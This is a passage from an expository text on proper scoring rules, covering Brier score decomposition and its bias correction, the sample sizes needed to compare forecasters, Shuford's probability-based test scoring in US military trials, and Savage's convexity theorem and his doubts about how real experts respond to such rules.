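Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would rarely get a reliability term of zero, so our forecaster's 0.004 may be due to chance. If the true probability in a group is *p*, the observed frequency in *n*ₖ cases differs from *p* by chance, and the expected squared difference is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*ₖ. After weighting by *n*ₖ/*N*, each group adds *p*(1 − *p*)/*N* to the expected reliability term, however many cases it contains. With groups at 0.8 and 0.2 and 100 days, the expected term is 0.0032, most of the 0.004 we observed. With ten groups centred on 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, it would be about 0.017.

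Ferro and Fricker (2012), in *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score*, showed that the usual estimates overstate reliability and understate uncertainty, while resolution can go either way. They also proved that no decomposition can be entirely free of bias, and proposed one with smaller biases. Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, gives their formulas. For each group of *n*ₖ forecasts, of which *r*ₖ came true, we calculate *r*ₖ(*n*ₖ − *r*ₖ) / (*n*ₖ(*n*ₖ − 1)), add these up and divide by *N*. In our example the result is 0.0038. We subtract it from both reliability and resolution, then add *b*(1 − *b*)/(*N* − 1), or 0.0024, to both resolution and uncertainty:

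| | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Murphy's estimate | 0.0040 | 0.0600 | 0.2400 | 0.184 |
| Bias-corrected | 0.0002 | 0.0586 | 0.2424 | 0.184 |

The correction removes almost all of her apparent miscalibration. A direct calculation also suggests that luck could explain it, since if the chance of rain really was 0.8 on those 40 days, it would rain on 28 or fewer of them about 9% of the time. But the correction doesn't reduce noise. Siegert simulated sets of 250 forecasts with a true reliability term of 0.034. The correction reduced the average error from +0.003 to −0.001, but individual estimates still had a standard deviation of 0.012. Corrected terms can even be negative.

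People who use only round numbers repeat the same probabilities, so their forecasts are already grouped. Statistical models rarely give the same probability twice. If no probability repeats, every group has one member and an observed frequency of 0 or 1. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) points out that the decomposition then becomes trivial, with a reliability term equal to the whole Brier score. Analysts therefore put similar forecasts into bins, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2. The terms then describe rounded forecasts instead of the ones issued, and may not add up to the actual score. In Siegert's analysis of ten years of daily temperature forecasts, they added up to 0.0875, while the score was 0.0868.

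That discrepancy is harmless, but the choice of bins can matter much more. In *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020) drew reliability diagrams for 86 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger. The diagrams looked very different with nine, ten and eleven equal bins.

Their alternative, CORP, sets the bins by isotonic regression, which assumes that a higher forecast should never go with a lower frequency. We list the forecasts from lowest to highest with their outcomes. Wherever a group has a higher frequency than the next one up, we merge the two, and we repeat this until the frequencies never fall. Suppose the forecasts are 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 and the outcomes are 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1. The 1 at 0.3 comes before the 0 at 0.4, so we merge them into a group with frequency 0.5. The recalibrated forecasts are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. We then compare the scores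 of the original, recalibrated and base-rate forecasts, as Siegert does. If the forecaster uses a few fixed probabilities and the frequencies already rise with them, as in our rain example, the results equal Murphy's.

For Niamey, Dimitriadis and colleagues obtained these figures, in which miscalibration and discrimination take the place of reliability and resolution:

| Forecast | Score | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty |
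| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| European weather centre's ensemble | 0.266 | 0.066 | 0.044 | 0.244 |
| Ensemble after statistical correction | 0.232 | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.244 |
| Forecast from past climate | 0.234 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.244 |
| Statistical model of rainfall data | 0.206 | 0.017 | 0.056 | 0.244 |

The ensemble, a set of 52 runs of a world-leading weather model, had a Brier score of 0.266, which was worse than always forecasting the base rate. Yet it discriminated between wet and dry days better than two of the three forecasts that beat it. Its poor score came mostly from miscalibrated probabilities. When it gave rain a probability between about 0.4 and 0.8, it rained 48% of the time. A user who saw only the score might have discarded the forecast instead of recalibrating it.

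CORP removes the arbitrary bins, but chance still affects the result. In the five-forecast example the miscalibration term is 0.066, as large as the ensemble's, but five forecasts are too few to reveal much about anyone's calibration. Recalibrating forecasts on the same outcomes used to score them always makes the recalibrated forecasts look better than they are. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* makes the same criticism of Murphy's decomposition, which overstates how good the forecasts could become. Dimitriadis and colleagues therefore draw a band around the diagonal to show where a calibrated forecaster's curve would usually fall. Only departures beyond the band are good evidence of miscalibration.

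A forum post, *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, describes a check that needs no bins. A forecaster who says *p* and means it expects a penalty of *p*(1 − *p*), so we can compare her actual score with the one her forecasts imply. Our forecaster should have expected a penalty of 0.16 every day, and her average was 0.184. With 100 days the standard error is 0.024, so the gap is unremarkable. The check can't test forecasts of 0.5, because their penalty is 0.25 whatever happens.

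### How many questions it takes to separate two forecasters

The standard error of an average Brier score is the standard deviation of the individual penalties divided by √*N*. For our forecaster that is 0.256/10, or about 0.026, so her long-run score could plausibly be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.23. Her score beats the base rate's by 0.056, which is only about twice the standard error of that difference, so a hundred days are barely enough to show that she has any skill.

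Suppose a colleague says 0.7 on the days when she says 0.8 and otherwise agrees with her, and that the long-run frequencies really are 0.7 on those days and 0.2 on the rest. His expected score is 0.180, which is 0.004 better than hers. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level, we would need about 1,700 days if they forecast the same days, or about 56,000 days each if they forecast different days in the same climate. Forecasting the same days cancels most of the luck, because a surprising storm worsens both their scores.

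We can turn this into a rough rule. Let one forecaster always state the true probability, and let the other always miss it by *d*. The expected difference between their penalties on a question is *d*², and its standard deviation is 2*d*√(*p*(1 − *p*)), which is simply *d* when *p* is one half. For a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference we need about 7.84/*d*² questions:

| Size of the weaker forecaster's error | Questions needed, if both answer all of them |
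| --- | --- |
| 0.20 | about 200 |
| 0.10 | about 780 |
| 0.05 | about 3,100 |

Real comparisons are usually harder, because both forecasters make errors. If their errors are independent, 0.10 for one and 0.15 for the other, it takes roughly 1,600 questions to tell which is better. Many studies have smaller samples. Hoessly cites a review of clinical prediction models in which the median sample was 1,250 patients and a quarter of the samples had about 350 or fewer. In his simulations with 300 patients and evenly spread risks, 95% of the scores fell between 0.144 and 0.190 for perfect predictions, and between 0.156 and 0.203 for predictions with errors of up to 0.2.

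All these figures, like the standard bands and error bars, depend on the questions being independent. But rainy days come in spells, and a single financial crisis can settle twenty questions about banks at once. If our 100 days consist of 20 spells of five days, and the penalties within a spell have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the average is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3 times as large. The average is then about as precise as one from 33 independent forecasts.

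## How did Shuford turn a test into a measurement of belief?

A teacher giving a test already knows the right answers and wants to measure what the student believes, whereas people ask a weather forecaster for probabilities to learn about the weather. In 1966 Emir Shuford, Arthur Albert and Edward Massengill published a way of scoring tests, which they called admissible probability measurement, under which students do best by stating how probable they really think each answer is. Shuford and Massengill developed it through their own company in Massachusetts, with money from the US Department of Defense.

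### What a tick leaves out

Suppose a question has three possible answers and is worth one point if the student ticks the right one. A student who gives the answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 does best to tick the first, as does a classmate who is 98% sure of it and another who only slightly favours it over the other two. In *Rationale of Computer-Administered Admissible Probability Measurement*, a report for the RAND Corporation, Shuford and Brown (1974) point out that a teacher can infer from a correct tick only that the student was not misinformed. She may know the subject thoroughly or have no idea.

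Taking marks off for wrong answers doesn't solve the problem. Under the usual correction for guessing, a wrong answer to a three-answer question loses half a point, so ticking an answer with probability *p* has an expected score of *p* − (1 − *p*)/2. This is zero when *p* is one third and positive above that. The answer a student thinks most likely always has a probability of at least one third, so Massengill and Shuford showed that she never gains by leaving the question blank.

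Testers had been trying to record students' confidence for about forty years, according to a review by Echternacht (1971), *The Use of Confidence Testing in Objective Tests*. One obvious scheme lets the student spread 100 points over the answers and gives her as many marks as she put on the right one. If our student spreads her points honestly, she expects 0.5 × 50 + 0.3 × 30 + 0.2 × 20 = 38 marks. But each point is worth an expected 0.5 of a mark on the first answer and only 0.3 or 0.2 on the others, so she does best by putting all 100 on the first, for an expected 50. Scoring by absolute error has the same flaw. Once students notice it, the teacher learns only which answer each of them favours.

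In *Airman Qualifying Examination-66 Administered as a Confidence Test*, Shuford and Massengill thought this helped to explain why earlier attempts to measure confidence had disappointed. Every scoring system they examined was either too vague for students to know how to score well or rewarded them for misstating their confidence.

### The reproducing property

Shuford, Albert and Massengill called strictly proper scoring systems "reproducing", and they worked out which systems have this property for questions with two possible answers.

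Let *r* be the probability the student states for the first answer. She scores *f*(*r*) if that answer is right and *g*(*r*) if the other one is. If she believes the first answer has probability *p*, her expected score is *pf*(*r*) + (1 − *p*)*g*(*r*), and a small increase in *r* changes it at the rate

*pf*′(*r*) + (1 − *p*)*g*′(*r*)

For honesty to be best, this rate must be zero at *r* = *p*, whatever *p* is. That requires *f*′(*p*)/(1 − *p*) to equal −*g*′(*p*)/*p*. If we call their common value *h*(*p*), the condition becomes

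*f*′(*r*) = (1 − *r*)*h*(*r*) and *g*′(*r*) = −*rh*(*r*)

Substituting these into the rate of change gives (*p* − *r*)*h*(*r*). As long as *h* is positive, the expected score rises until *r* reaches *p* and then falls. Any positive function will do, so there are infinitely many reproducing systems. If *h* is 2 everywhere, we get Brier's score with its sign reversed. If *h*(*r*) is 1/(*r*(1 − *r*)), the student scores log *r* when the first answer is right and log(1 − *r*) when the second is.

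With three or more answers, the score may also depend on how the student spread her probability over the wrong ones. If she gave the right answer 0.5, her Brier penalty is 0.5 if the rest went to a single wrong answer and 0.375 if she split it equally between two. Shuford, Albert and Massengill found that the only reproducing systems that depend solely on *r*, the probability given to the right answer, are logarithmic, with the score *A* log *r* + *B*, where *A* is positive.

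To see why, let *S*(*r*) be the score for giving the right answer probability *r*. If a student moves a little probability from the second answer to the first, her expected score rises at the rate *p*₁*S*′(*r*₁) and falls at the rate *p*₂*S*′(*r*₂). These rates must be equal when she reports her true beliefs, so *p*₁*S*′(*p*₁) = *p*₂*S*′(*p*₂). With two answers, *p*₂ is always 1 − *p*₁, and many functions meet the requirement. With three, *p*₁ can stay the same while *p*₂ changes, so *pS*′(*p*) must be the same number for every *p*. If that number is *A*, then *S*′(*p*) = *A*/*p*, so *S* is logarithmic.

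### Fifteen points up, eighty-five down

Shuford and Brown scored each question as

*S* = 50 log₁₀(*kr*)

where *k* is the number of answers and *r* is the probability the student gave to the right one. Multiplying by *k* ensures that a student who spreads her probability equally scores zero. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so they did not let *r* fall below 0.01. In their worked scores, a student who puts everything on one answer counts as having given each of the others 0.01.

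| Probability given to the right answer | Score with two answers | Score with three answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | +15 | +24 |
| 0.8 | +10 | +19 |
| 0.5 | 0 | +9 |
| 0.2 | −20 | −11 |
| 0.1 | −35 | −26 |
| 0.01 | −85 | −76 |

The student who believes 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 now expects about 1.5 points if she reports those beliefs. If she puts everything on her favourite, she has an even chance of scoring 24 or −76 and expects −26. A student who knows nothing is sure to score zero if she admits it. If she claims certainty on a two-answer question, she expects (15 − 85)/2 = −35. On a three-answer question, she is wrong two times in three and expects almost −43.

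The floor of 0.01 slightly weakens the rule for students who are nearly certain. With two answers, a student who claims certainty scores 100 points less if wrong than if right, whereas without the floor the logarithmic penalty would be infinite. Anyone more than about 97% sure therefore has a slightly higher expected score by claiming certainty than by reporting their true belief. Shuford and Brown accepted some loss of accuracy for very small probabilities and suggested a much lower floor where these matter.

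On two-answer questions, a student needs nearly six right answers given with certainty to make up for one confident mistake. Shuford (1970) defended this severity in *Decision-Theoretic Psychometrics*, the final report on one of the military contracts. Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying probabilities, so the total score depends on the probability a student gave to the whole set of right answers. Shuford thought this suited practical skills, in which one mistaken belief can spoil everything. A learner driver who believes that the accelerator stops the car will fail however much else he knows. The argument is weaker for a vocabulary test, in which knowing one word rarely depends on knowing another.

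### The realism line

A student who reports her beliefs honestly may still be poorly calibrated. Shuford and Brown's basic check for this was the external validity graph, a reliability diagram for one student. It includes every possible answer on the test, even those she thought unlikely.

The graph needs a lot of data. Shuford and Brown's example came from one person who, after training, took 28 tests of 15 or 20 questions with three answers each. That makes at least 1,260 stated probabilities, while a single 15-question test yields only 45 per student.

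They therefore also fitted a straight line, *q* = *ap* + *b*, where *p* is the stated probability and *q* is the estimated frequency of right answers. The student overvalues what she knows if *a* is below 1 and undervalues it if *a* is above 1. They found the estimates fairly stable with a single test of 15 or 20 questions, provided the student used a reasonably wide range of probabilities. Her *k* probabilities for each question add up to 1 and exactly one answer is right, so the line always passes through the point where *p* and *q* both equal 1/*k*, and the slope determines the rest of the line.

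Suppose a student answers 50 two-answer questions, gives her favourite 0.9 every time and is right on 37. Answers she rated 0.9 were right 74% of the time and those she rated 0.1 were right 26% of the time, so *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.2. Four totals show what this means for her:

| | Total for 50 questions |
| --- | --- |
| What she expected, believing 0.9 | 400 |
| What she scored | 18 |
| What she would have scored by saying 0.74 | 130 |
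| What perfect knowledge would have scored | 753 |

She could have gained 112 points just by expressing less confidence in her answers, but she would have needed to know more to gain the remaining 620 or so. Like Murphy's decomposition of the Brier score, this calculation separates miscalibration from lack of knowledge. It also shares a weakness with that decomposition, because it corrects her probabilities using the same answers it then scores.

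The expected score of an honest student also measures how much information she thinks she has. The student in our example thought she had 400 points' worth but had 130, so she overrated her knowledge about threefold. Shuford and Brown made this comparison for 66 people taking their first test on a computer at RAND and found that most of them overrated their knowledge. The questions ranged from *Reader's Digest* vocabulary quizzes to a postgraduate econometrics examination.

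Eleven people took many more tests. After Shuford and Brown discarded the early ones, the ratio of perceived to actual information ranged from 2.44 to almost exactly 1, and nobody's was below 1. Three of the four most biased people had a master's degree or a doctorate. A nine-year-old and a twelve-year-old had ratios of 1.33 and 1.22, closer to 1 than those of seven of the nine adults. Eleven volunteers are too few to support much of a conclusion about children or graduates in general, but their results show that highly educated people can be poorly calibrated.

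A straight line also doesn't show whether a student distinguishes between the questions she knows well and the ones she doesn't. To measure this, Shuford and Brown compared her actual probabilities with a single average set applied to every question. On a 15-question test, the right answers were about 37 times as probable under a highly trained person's actual probabilities as under his average ones. For a beginner they were 0.2 times as probable, so varying his probabilities from question to question made his predictions worse.

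### Fewer topics, studied harder

The logarithmic score changes what it pays to study, at least in theory. The table compares how much of the possible gain a student expects on a two-answer question as she becomes surer of the right answer:

| Her probability for the right answer | Right-or-wrong marking | Logarithmic score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.6 | 20% | 3% |
| 0.75 | 50% | 19% |
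| 0.9 | 80% | 53% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

Shuford and Brown assumed that each hour of study removes the same fraction of a student's remaining uncertainty. Under right-or-wrong marking, she gains points fastest in her first few minutes on a topic, so if she has little time she should learn a bit of everything. Under the logarithmic score, she gains the most points per hour if she studies a topic until she is about 89% sure, so she should study fewer topics and learn them better.

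She also has more reason to abandon difficult topics. When Shuford and Brown gave the student's time a value, a topic had to be about three times as easy to learn before it was worth studying under the logarithmic score. They thought that students would retain little from superficial cramming after a few days, but that mastering only part of a subject might be useless too. They had no evidence on whether real students respond in this way. Their analysis also assumes that students want the highest expected score, which may not be true if there is a prize or a pass mark.

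### What the trials found

In 1966, Shuford and Massengill wrote that their method looked like the beginning of a revolution in psychometrics, the science of mental testing. In *How to Shorten a Test and Increase Its Reliability and Validity*, Shuford calculated that tests could be shorter and just as informative, assuming the method eliminated guessing entirely. By 1970 he was recommending it for selecting recruits, deciding promotions and evaluating new weapons. In *Quantifying Uncertainty into Numerical Probabilities for the Reporting of Intelligence*, Brown and Shuford (1973) proposed that intelligence services report in numerical probabilities too, because these are more precise than words and can be scored afterwards.

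The military first wanted to know whether ordinary recruits could use the method. In January 1968, 61 airmen at Lackland Air Force Base in Texas had about an hour of instruction and then took the 150 multiple-choice questions of the Air Force's entrance test. Beside every answer they wrote a letter from A, for no confidence, to Z, for complete confidence. For each airman, the answers marked Z were right more often than the answers he rated highest on each question were overall, so the letters recorded information that would have been lost if he had only ticked one answer per question.

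That is a modest standard, and the airmen differed widely. One was right on about 92% of the answers he marked Z, though the answers he favoured were right only about 55% of the time. Another treated nearly every answer as either right or wrong, so his paper looked much like an ordinary test. A third was right on only about 60% of the answers he claimed to be certain of, although he had got 70% of all the questions right when he took the same test before enlisting.

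Eight months later, 98 officer candidates at the same base took a 58-question leadership test in this way, as Shuford and Massengill describe in *Confidence Testing at the Officer Training School, Lackland Air Force Base*. About four-fifths finished well within the usual hour and a half. The new scores changed the rankings considerably. One candidate came 14th, but 44 of those ranked below him would have beaten him if the test had counted only favourite answers. Shuford and Massengill regarded such cases as errors of the ordinary test. This assumes that their score measured knowledge better. Showing that would take outside evidence, such as how well the candidates later did the job.

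*An Evaluation of the Feasibility of Confidence Testing As a Diagnostic Aid* (Echternacht, Sellman and colleagues, 1971) reports a trial at Chanute Air Force Base in Illinois that looked for practical benefits from two kinds of confidence testing in courses for jet engine mechanics and ground equipment repairmen. In one kind, students distributed 100 points. With either kind, examination grades rose slightly and students needed slightly fewer remedial sessions, but scoring took somewhat longer. The other results were essentially null. The trial is weak evidence about Shuford's own method, but it gives little support to hopes that confidence testing would bring large benefits.

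By the end of his contract in 1970, Shuford had tried admissible probability measurement in fourteen military training programmes, and several schools were using it regularly. He had given instructors minimal preparation to find out how little they needed, and some of the trials failed badly as a result. He also concluded that using the word "confidence" had been a mistake. When he instead told students to place their score wisely on the answers, they learned the method in less than a quarter of the time.

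As far as Shuford knew, no selection test used the method and nobody was doing research towards one. He blamed test publishers, who had no reason to invest in something that would undermine their existing products, and the need for new statistics to analyse the results. Computers could do the explaining and scoring, and by 1974 RAND had programs running on several systems.

But a much simpler method offered most of the benefit. In *Alternative Response and Scoring Methods for Multiple-Choice Items*, Poizner, Nicewander and Gettys (1978) gave 507 psychology students fact sheets on obscure subjects such as Kentucky rifles. Each sheet let a student rule out a known number of the five answers to each question, so the experimenters knew how much each student knew. One group ticked an answer, another ranked all five from best to worst, and a third stated probabilities, which the experimenters scored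 logarithmically.

They compared the tests' reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences in knowledge. If everyone had used the methods perfectly, reliability would have been 0.56 for ticks, 0.73 for rankings and 1 for probabilities. In practice, rankings reached 0.66, and probabilities did about equally well once the experimenters had excluded two students who had evidently misunderstood or not cooperated. A test with ticks would have needed about 1.5 times as many questions to match the rankings and 1.6 times as many to match the probabilities. Stating probabilities was therefore more reliable than ticking, but students' difficulties with the method removed nearly all its theoretical advantage over ranking.

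In a second experiment, 63 more advanced students took vocabulary tests by all three methods, and probabilities were the most reliable. Poizner and colleagues thought practice might increase this advantage. They still recommended ranking for occasional tests, because it is easy to teach and scoring probabilities by hand takes far too long. They thought probabilities would suit computerised courses, where students would learn the method once and use it in many tests.

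## What did Savage prove about every such procedure, and what did he doubt?

Brier and Shuford each gave respondents a formula and had to convince them that honest answers were best. Savage pointed out that a questioner doesn't need the formula. In a passage from his 1971 paper, reproduced by Sono, he suggested finding out what a geologist thinks of an oil well by "offering to sell shares in the well at various prices". The geologist then only has to decide which shares are worth buying. Every proper scoring rule for a yes-or-no event works in much the same way.

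### Selling tickets at every price

Suppose a questioner offers ten tickets that each pay $1 if it rains tomorrow. The cheapest costs 5 cents, the next 15 cents, and so on up to 95 cents. A respondent who gives rain a probability of 0.7 values every ticket at 70 cents, so she buys the seven that cost 65 cents or less, for a total of $2.45. She gains $4.55 if it rains and loses $2.45 if it doesn't. If she also bought the eighth ticket, at 75 cents, or left out the seventh, she would be 5 cents worse off on average.

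Her purchases tell the questioner that her probability is between 0.65 and 0.75. To find out more, he can make the tickets smaller and the prices closer together. In the limit he sells a tiny ticket at every price from 0 to 1, and the whole set pays 1 if it rains. If she buys all the tickets with prices up to *r*, they pay *r* if it rains, and they cost her

∫₀ʳ *q* d*q* = *r*²/2

She therefore gains *r* − *r*²/2 if it rains and −*r*²/2 if it stays dry. If she believes that the probability of rain is *p*, she expects to gain

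*pr* − *r*²/2 = *p*²/2 − (*r* − *p*)²/2

which is greatest when *r* = *p*. Since *r* − *r*²/2 equals 1/2 − (1 − *r*)²/2, the list amounts to half the one-number Brier penalty, plus a bonus of one half whenever it rains. She gets the bonus whatever she reports, so it doesn't affect her honesty, provided she can't influence the event.

The questioner sets all the prices in advance and only sells, so the respondent can't gain by guessing his intentions, whereas she might with de Finetti's bets. He loses money on average, because she expects to gain *p*²/2, but he can charge a fixed fee for taking part without changing her best choice. Savage made a similar point about experts' wages, and concluded that no scoring rule is a bargain for the questioner.

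With several possible outcomes, the questioner can sell a separate list of tickets for each. *Better prediction of probabilities through auctions*, a 2015 blog post, gives the respondent's total payoff when outcome *i* occurs as *r*ᵢ − ½ Σⱼ *r*ⱼ², which is again a quadratic rule. The respondent has to pay for the losing tickets too. If she paid only for tickets on the outcome that occurred, and her reports had to add up to 1, someone who believed 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 would do best to report about 0.61, 0.35 and 0.03.

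Economists often use a version with chances in place of prices. Healy's 2026 lecture slides, *ExpEcon Methods*, describe a list of 100 rows. In each row the respondent chooses between $8 if the event happens and $8 with a stated chance, which rises from 1% in the first row to 100% in the last. The experimenter draws one row at random and pays out whatever the respondent chose there. If she thinks the event has a 70% chance, she should prefer the event in the rows before row 70 and the stated chance in the rows after it. Misreporting only gives her the option she likes less in some rows.

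### Every proper rule is a convex curve

The questioner can offer different numbers of tickets at different prices, and the respondent still does best to buy every ticket that costs less than her probability. If he offers *h*(*r*) tickets at price *r*, buying them adds (1 − *r*)*h*(*r*) to her gain if the event happens and subtracts *rh*(*r*) if it doesn't. These are the conditions that Shuford, Albert and Massengill derived for questions with two answers, so their function *h* is the number of tickets offered at each price. A constant *h* gives a quadratic rule, while the logarithmic rule offers far more tickets at prices near 0 and 1. Gneiting and Raftery (2004), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, credit Mark Schervish with showing in 1989 that proper rules for yes-or-no events have this form, given some technical conditions.

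John McCarthy in 1956 and Savage in 1971 described proper rules with a curve instead of a list, and their description also works for more than two outcomes. Let *G*(*p*) be the expected score of a respondent who believes *p* and reports it. The theorem is that a rule is proper if and only if *G* is convex and the scores for each report *r* come from the tangent to *G* at *r*. A curve is convex if the straight line between any two of its points never passes below it.

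To find the scores, draw *G* above a horizontal axis that runs from 0 to 1, and draw the tangent at *r*. The height of the tangent at the right-hand edge is the score if the event happens, and its height at the left-hand edge is the score if it doesn't:

*S*(*r*, 1) = *G*(*r*) + (1 − *r*)*G*′(*r*)

*S*(*r*, 0) = *G*(*r*) − *rG*′(*r*)

*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends this as perhaps the best way to think about proper scoring rules. The proof that such a rule rewards honesty takes only a few lines. A respondent who believes *p* and reports *r* expects

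*pS*(*r*, 1) + (1 − *p*)*S*(*r*, 0) = *G*(*r*) + (*p* − *r*)*G*′(*r*)

The right-hand side is the height at *p* of the tangent drawn at *r*. A tangent to a convex curve never rises above the curve, so her expected score can't exceed *G*(*p*), and it equals *G*(*p*) if she reports *p*. If the curve has no straight stretches, every other report gives her a lower expected score, and the rule is strictly proper.

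For the other direction, Healy builds the curve out of bets. Suppose the respondent can choose between $100 if it rains, $100 if it stays dry, and $75 for certain. Her expected winnings from the three, plotted against her probability of rain, form a rising line, a falling line and a flat one. She does best to bet on dry weather below 0.25, take the $75 between 0.25 and 0.75, and bet on rain above 0.75. The upper edge of any set of straight lines is convex. Under a proper rule, every possible report is a bet of this kind, and the line for *r* must reach the upper edge at *r*, because somebody who believes *r* can do no better than to report *r*. The line touches the edge there without crossing it, so it is a tangent.

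In the 2019 lecture notes *Convexity and incentive design*, Border calls the proof "surprisingly easy". According to Border, McCarthy stated more or less this result without proving it, and Hendrickson and Buehler published a full proof only in 1971. Savage described his version as "figurative". Gneiting and Raftery later made it rigorous, allowing for curves with corners, where the tangent isn't unique, and for infinite penalties like those of the logarithmic score.

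We can check the theorem on Brier's score by taking *G*(*p*) = *p*² + (1 − *p*)², whose slope is 4*p* − 2. If the event happens, the score is

*r*² + (1 − *r*)² + (1 − *r*)(4*r* − 2) = 1 − 2(1 − *r*)²

This is 1 minus Brier's original two-class score. At *r* = 0.7 the curve has a height of 0.58 and a slope of 0.8, so the tangent there reaches 0.82 at probability 1 and 0.02 at probability 0. A forecaster who believes 0.9 but reports 0.7 expects 0.9 × 0.82 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.74, while if she reported 0.9 she would expect *G*(0.9) = 0.82. The difference of 0.08 is the gap at 0.9 between the curve and the tangent.

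Other curves give other rules:

| Rule | *G*(*p*) | Score if the event happens | Score if it doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Price list | *p*²/2 | *r* − *r*²/2 | −*r*²/2 |
| 1 minus Brier's two-class score | *p*² + (1 − *p*)² | 1 − 2(1 − *r*)² | 1 − 2*r*² |
| Logarithmic | *p* log *p* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*) | log *r* | log(1 − *r*) |
| Spherical | √(*p*² + (1 − *p*)²) | *r*/√(*r*² + (1 − *r*)²) | (1 − *r*)/√(*r*² + (1 − *r*)²) |

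A convex *G* doesn't make a rule proper unless the scores also come from its tangents. If the score is 1 minus the absolute error, an honest respondent's expected score is *p*² + (1 − *p*)², the same curve as for Brier's score. But the line for a report of *r* has a slope of 2*r* − 1, half that of the tangent at *r*, so it generally crosses the curve. This is why exaggerating raises the expected score under absolute error.

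With three outcomes, *G* is a surface above a triangle, and the tangent is a plane whose heights at the three corners are the scores. Savage observed that there are as many proper rules for three outcomes as there are convex functions over that triangle.

### A share in a business

Savage also interpreted the theorem economically, an idea he credited to McCarthy's paper. Suppose an oil company can drill a well for $400,000 that will yield $1 million if there is oil and nothing otherwise. The company should drill if the probability of oil is above 0.4. It asks a geologist for that probability, promises to act on her answer, and gives her 1% of any profit or loss. She gains $6,000 if the company drills and finds oil, loses $4,000 if the well is dry, and gets nothing if the company doesn't drill.

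If she believes the probability is 0.6, she expects $2,000 from drilling, so she wants to report a number above 0.4. If she believes it is 0.1, drilling would cost her $3,000 on average, so she wants to report a number below 0.4. She never gains by misreporting her belief, but she also loses nothing by reporting 0.9 when she believes 0.5, since the company drills in both cases. Her share is therefore a proper rule but not a strictly proper one. On the graph, *G* is flat up to 0.4 and then rises in a straight line.

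A share becomes strictly proper if each probability has a different best action. Suppose the company can choose the scale *a* of its operation, which brings in *a* if there is oil and costs *a*²/2 either way. The best scale is *a* = *p*, so a company that acts on a report of *r* makes *r* − *r*²/2 if there is oil and −*r*²/2 if there isn't. These are the payoffs from the price list. We can also think of each ticket as a tiny well that costs *q* to drill and brings in 1 if there is oil.

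The argument works for any decision, and Dawid and Musio give a one-line proof in *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014). If the decision-maker takes the action that is best according to the respondent's report, the respondent cannot expect a false report to lead to a better action than an honest one would. The converse holds almost by definition, as *Persuasive Privacy* (2026) shows, because we can turn any proper rule into a decision problem by treating the choice of a report as the decision and the score as its payoff. The business may therefore be imaginary, and Savage wrote of a share in "a real or a fictional business".

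Savage liked this view because it explains why some errors seem worse than others. If someone is fairly sure that the home team will win, a tie seems to prove her less wrong than a defeat does. He thought this was because people have in mind uses of the forecast for which a tie would do less damage. A questioner who knows how he will use the answers can build these differences into the score. Fang, Stinchcombe and Whinston (2010), in *Proper scoring rules with arbitrary value functions*, suggest making an expert's expected payment equal to what her report is worth to the questioner, so that she will investigate only when the answer is worth more than her effort.

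*Informational Substitutes* (2017) proves that this equivalence extends to the value of information. For any decision problem, there is a proper scoring rule under which every piece of evidence is worth exactly as much to the respondent as to the decision-maker.

### Savage's doubts about real respondents

Savage ended his paper with a section called "Practical sidelights". He admitted that he had done no practical work on elicitation, but thought that the mathematics would be misleading without some discussion of how people might use it.

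The theorem assumes that the respondent has a definite probability *p*, but Savage worried that her probability might be vague. Proper rules give her only a weak reason to work out the number precisely, since small errors barely raise her expected penalty. If she can't tell whether her probability is 0.65 or 0.70, choosing the wrong one adds only 0.0025 to that penalty under the one-number Brier score. Higher stakes would make her think harder, but Savage warned that large payments distort answers in other ways. He hoped that small or even symbolic payments, on top of an expert's ordinary fee, would be enough.

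He also doubted that untrained people would understand the rules. He thought most wouldn't follow a rule that mentioned logarithms or even squares, and that many people with mathematical training couldn't calculate well enough to use it. He suggested tables, graphs, computers or the slide rules that Shuford and Massengill's company made. He saw no point in withholding an explanation. Once a respondent knows what a personal probability is and that honesty is in her interest, she can largely ignore the formula.

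Savage observed that professional experts want "to appear worthy, as opposed to simply being worthy", of keeping their jobs and being promoted. A geologist who believes a well has a 0.5 chance of striking oil might say 0.8 because confident people seem competent, or 0.3 because her managers would remember a dry well. Either answer lowers her expected score, but she may care more about her career. Savage thought this problem affected every use of proper scoring rules with professional experts, including his own proposal to give them a share in the business.

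Correcting an expert's answers can make matters worse. Suppose you notice that your geologist is too optimistic and start subtracting 0.1 from her probabilities. If she suspects this, she may add 0.1 to compensate, and you may then subtract more. Savage wrote that you may both be "on the escalator to perdition". The scoring rule still rewards her for reporting what she believes, but she now also wants to control the number you end up with.

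### The well that nobody drills

Savage's most serious objection concerned advice that determines whether anyone can check it. If an oil company will drill regardless of what its geologist says, it can use any proper scoring rule. But if the company doesn't drill because she says there is no oil, nobody finds out whether she was right. Savage called this problem "ubiquitous". If advice leads a surgeon not to operate, a firm not to market a product or a college not to admit a student, we never learn what would have happened otherwise.

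Scoring only the wells that the company drills gives the forecaster an incentive to misreport her beliefs. Suppose the company drills whenever she reports a probability above 0.4, charges her the one-number Brier penalty on those wells and charges her nothing on the rest. If she believes 0.6, an honest report has an expected penalty of 0.24, but she can avoid any penalty by reporting 0.3. The company then skips a well worth drilling. Suppose instead that it pays her 1 minus the penalty for each well it drills and nothing for the rest. If she believes 0.1, an honest report earns her nothing, but a report of 0.41 earns her an expected 0.81. The company then drills a well that will probably be dry.

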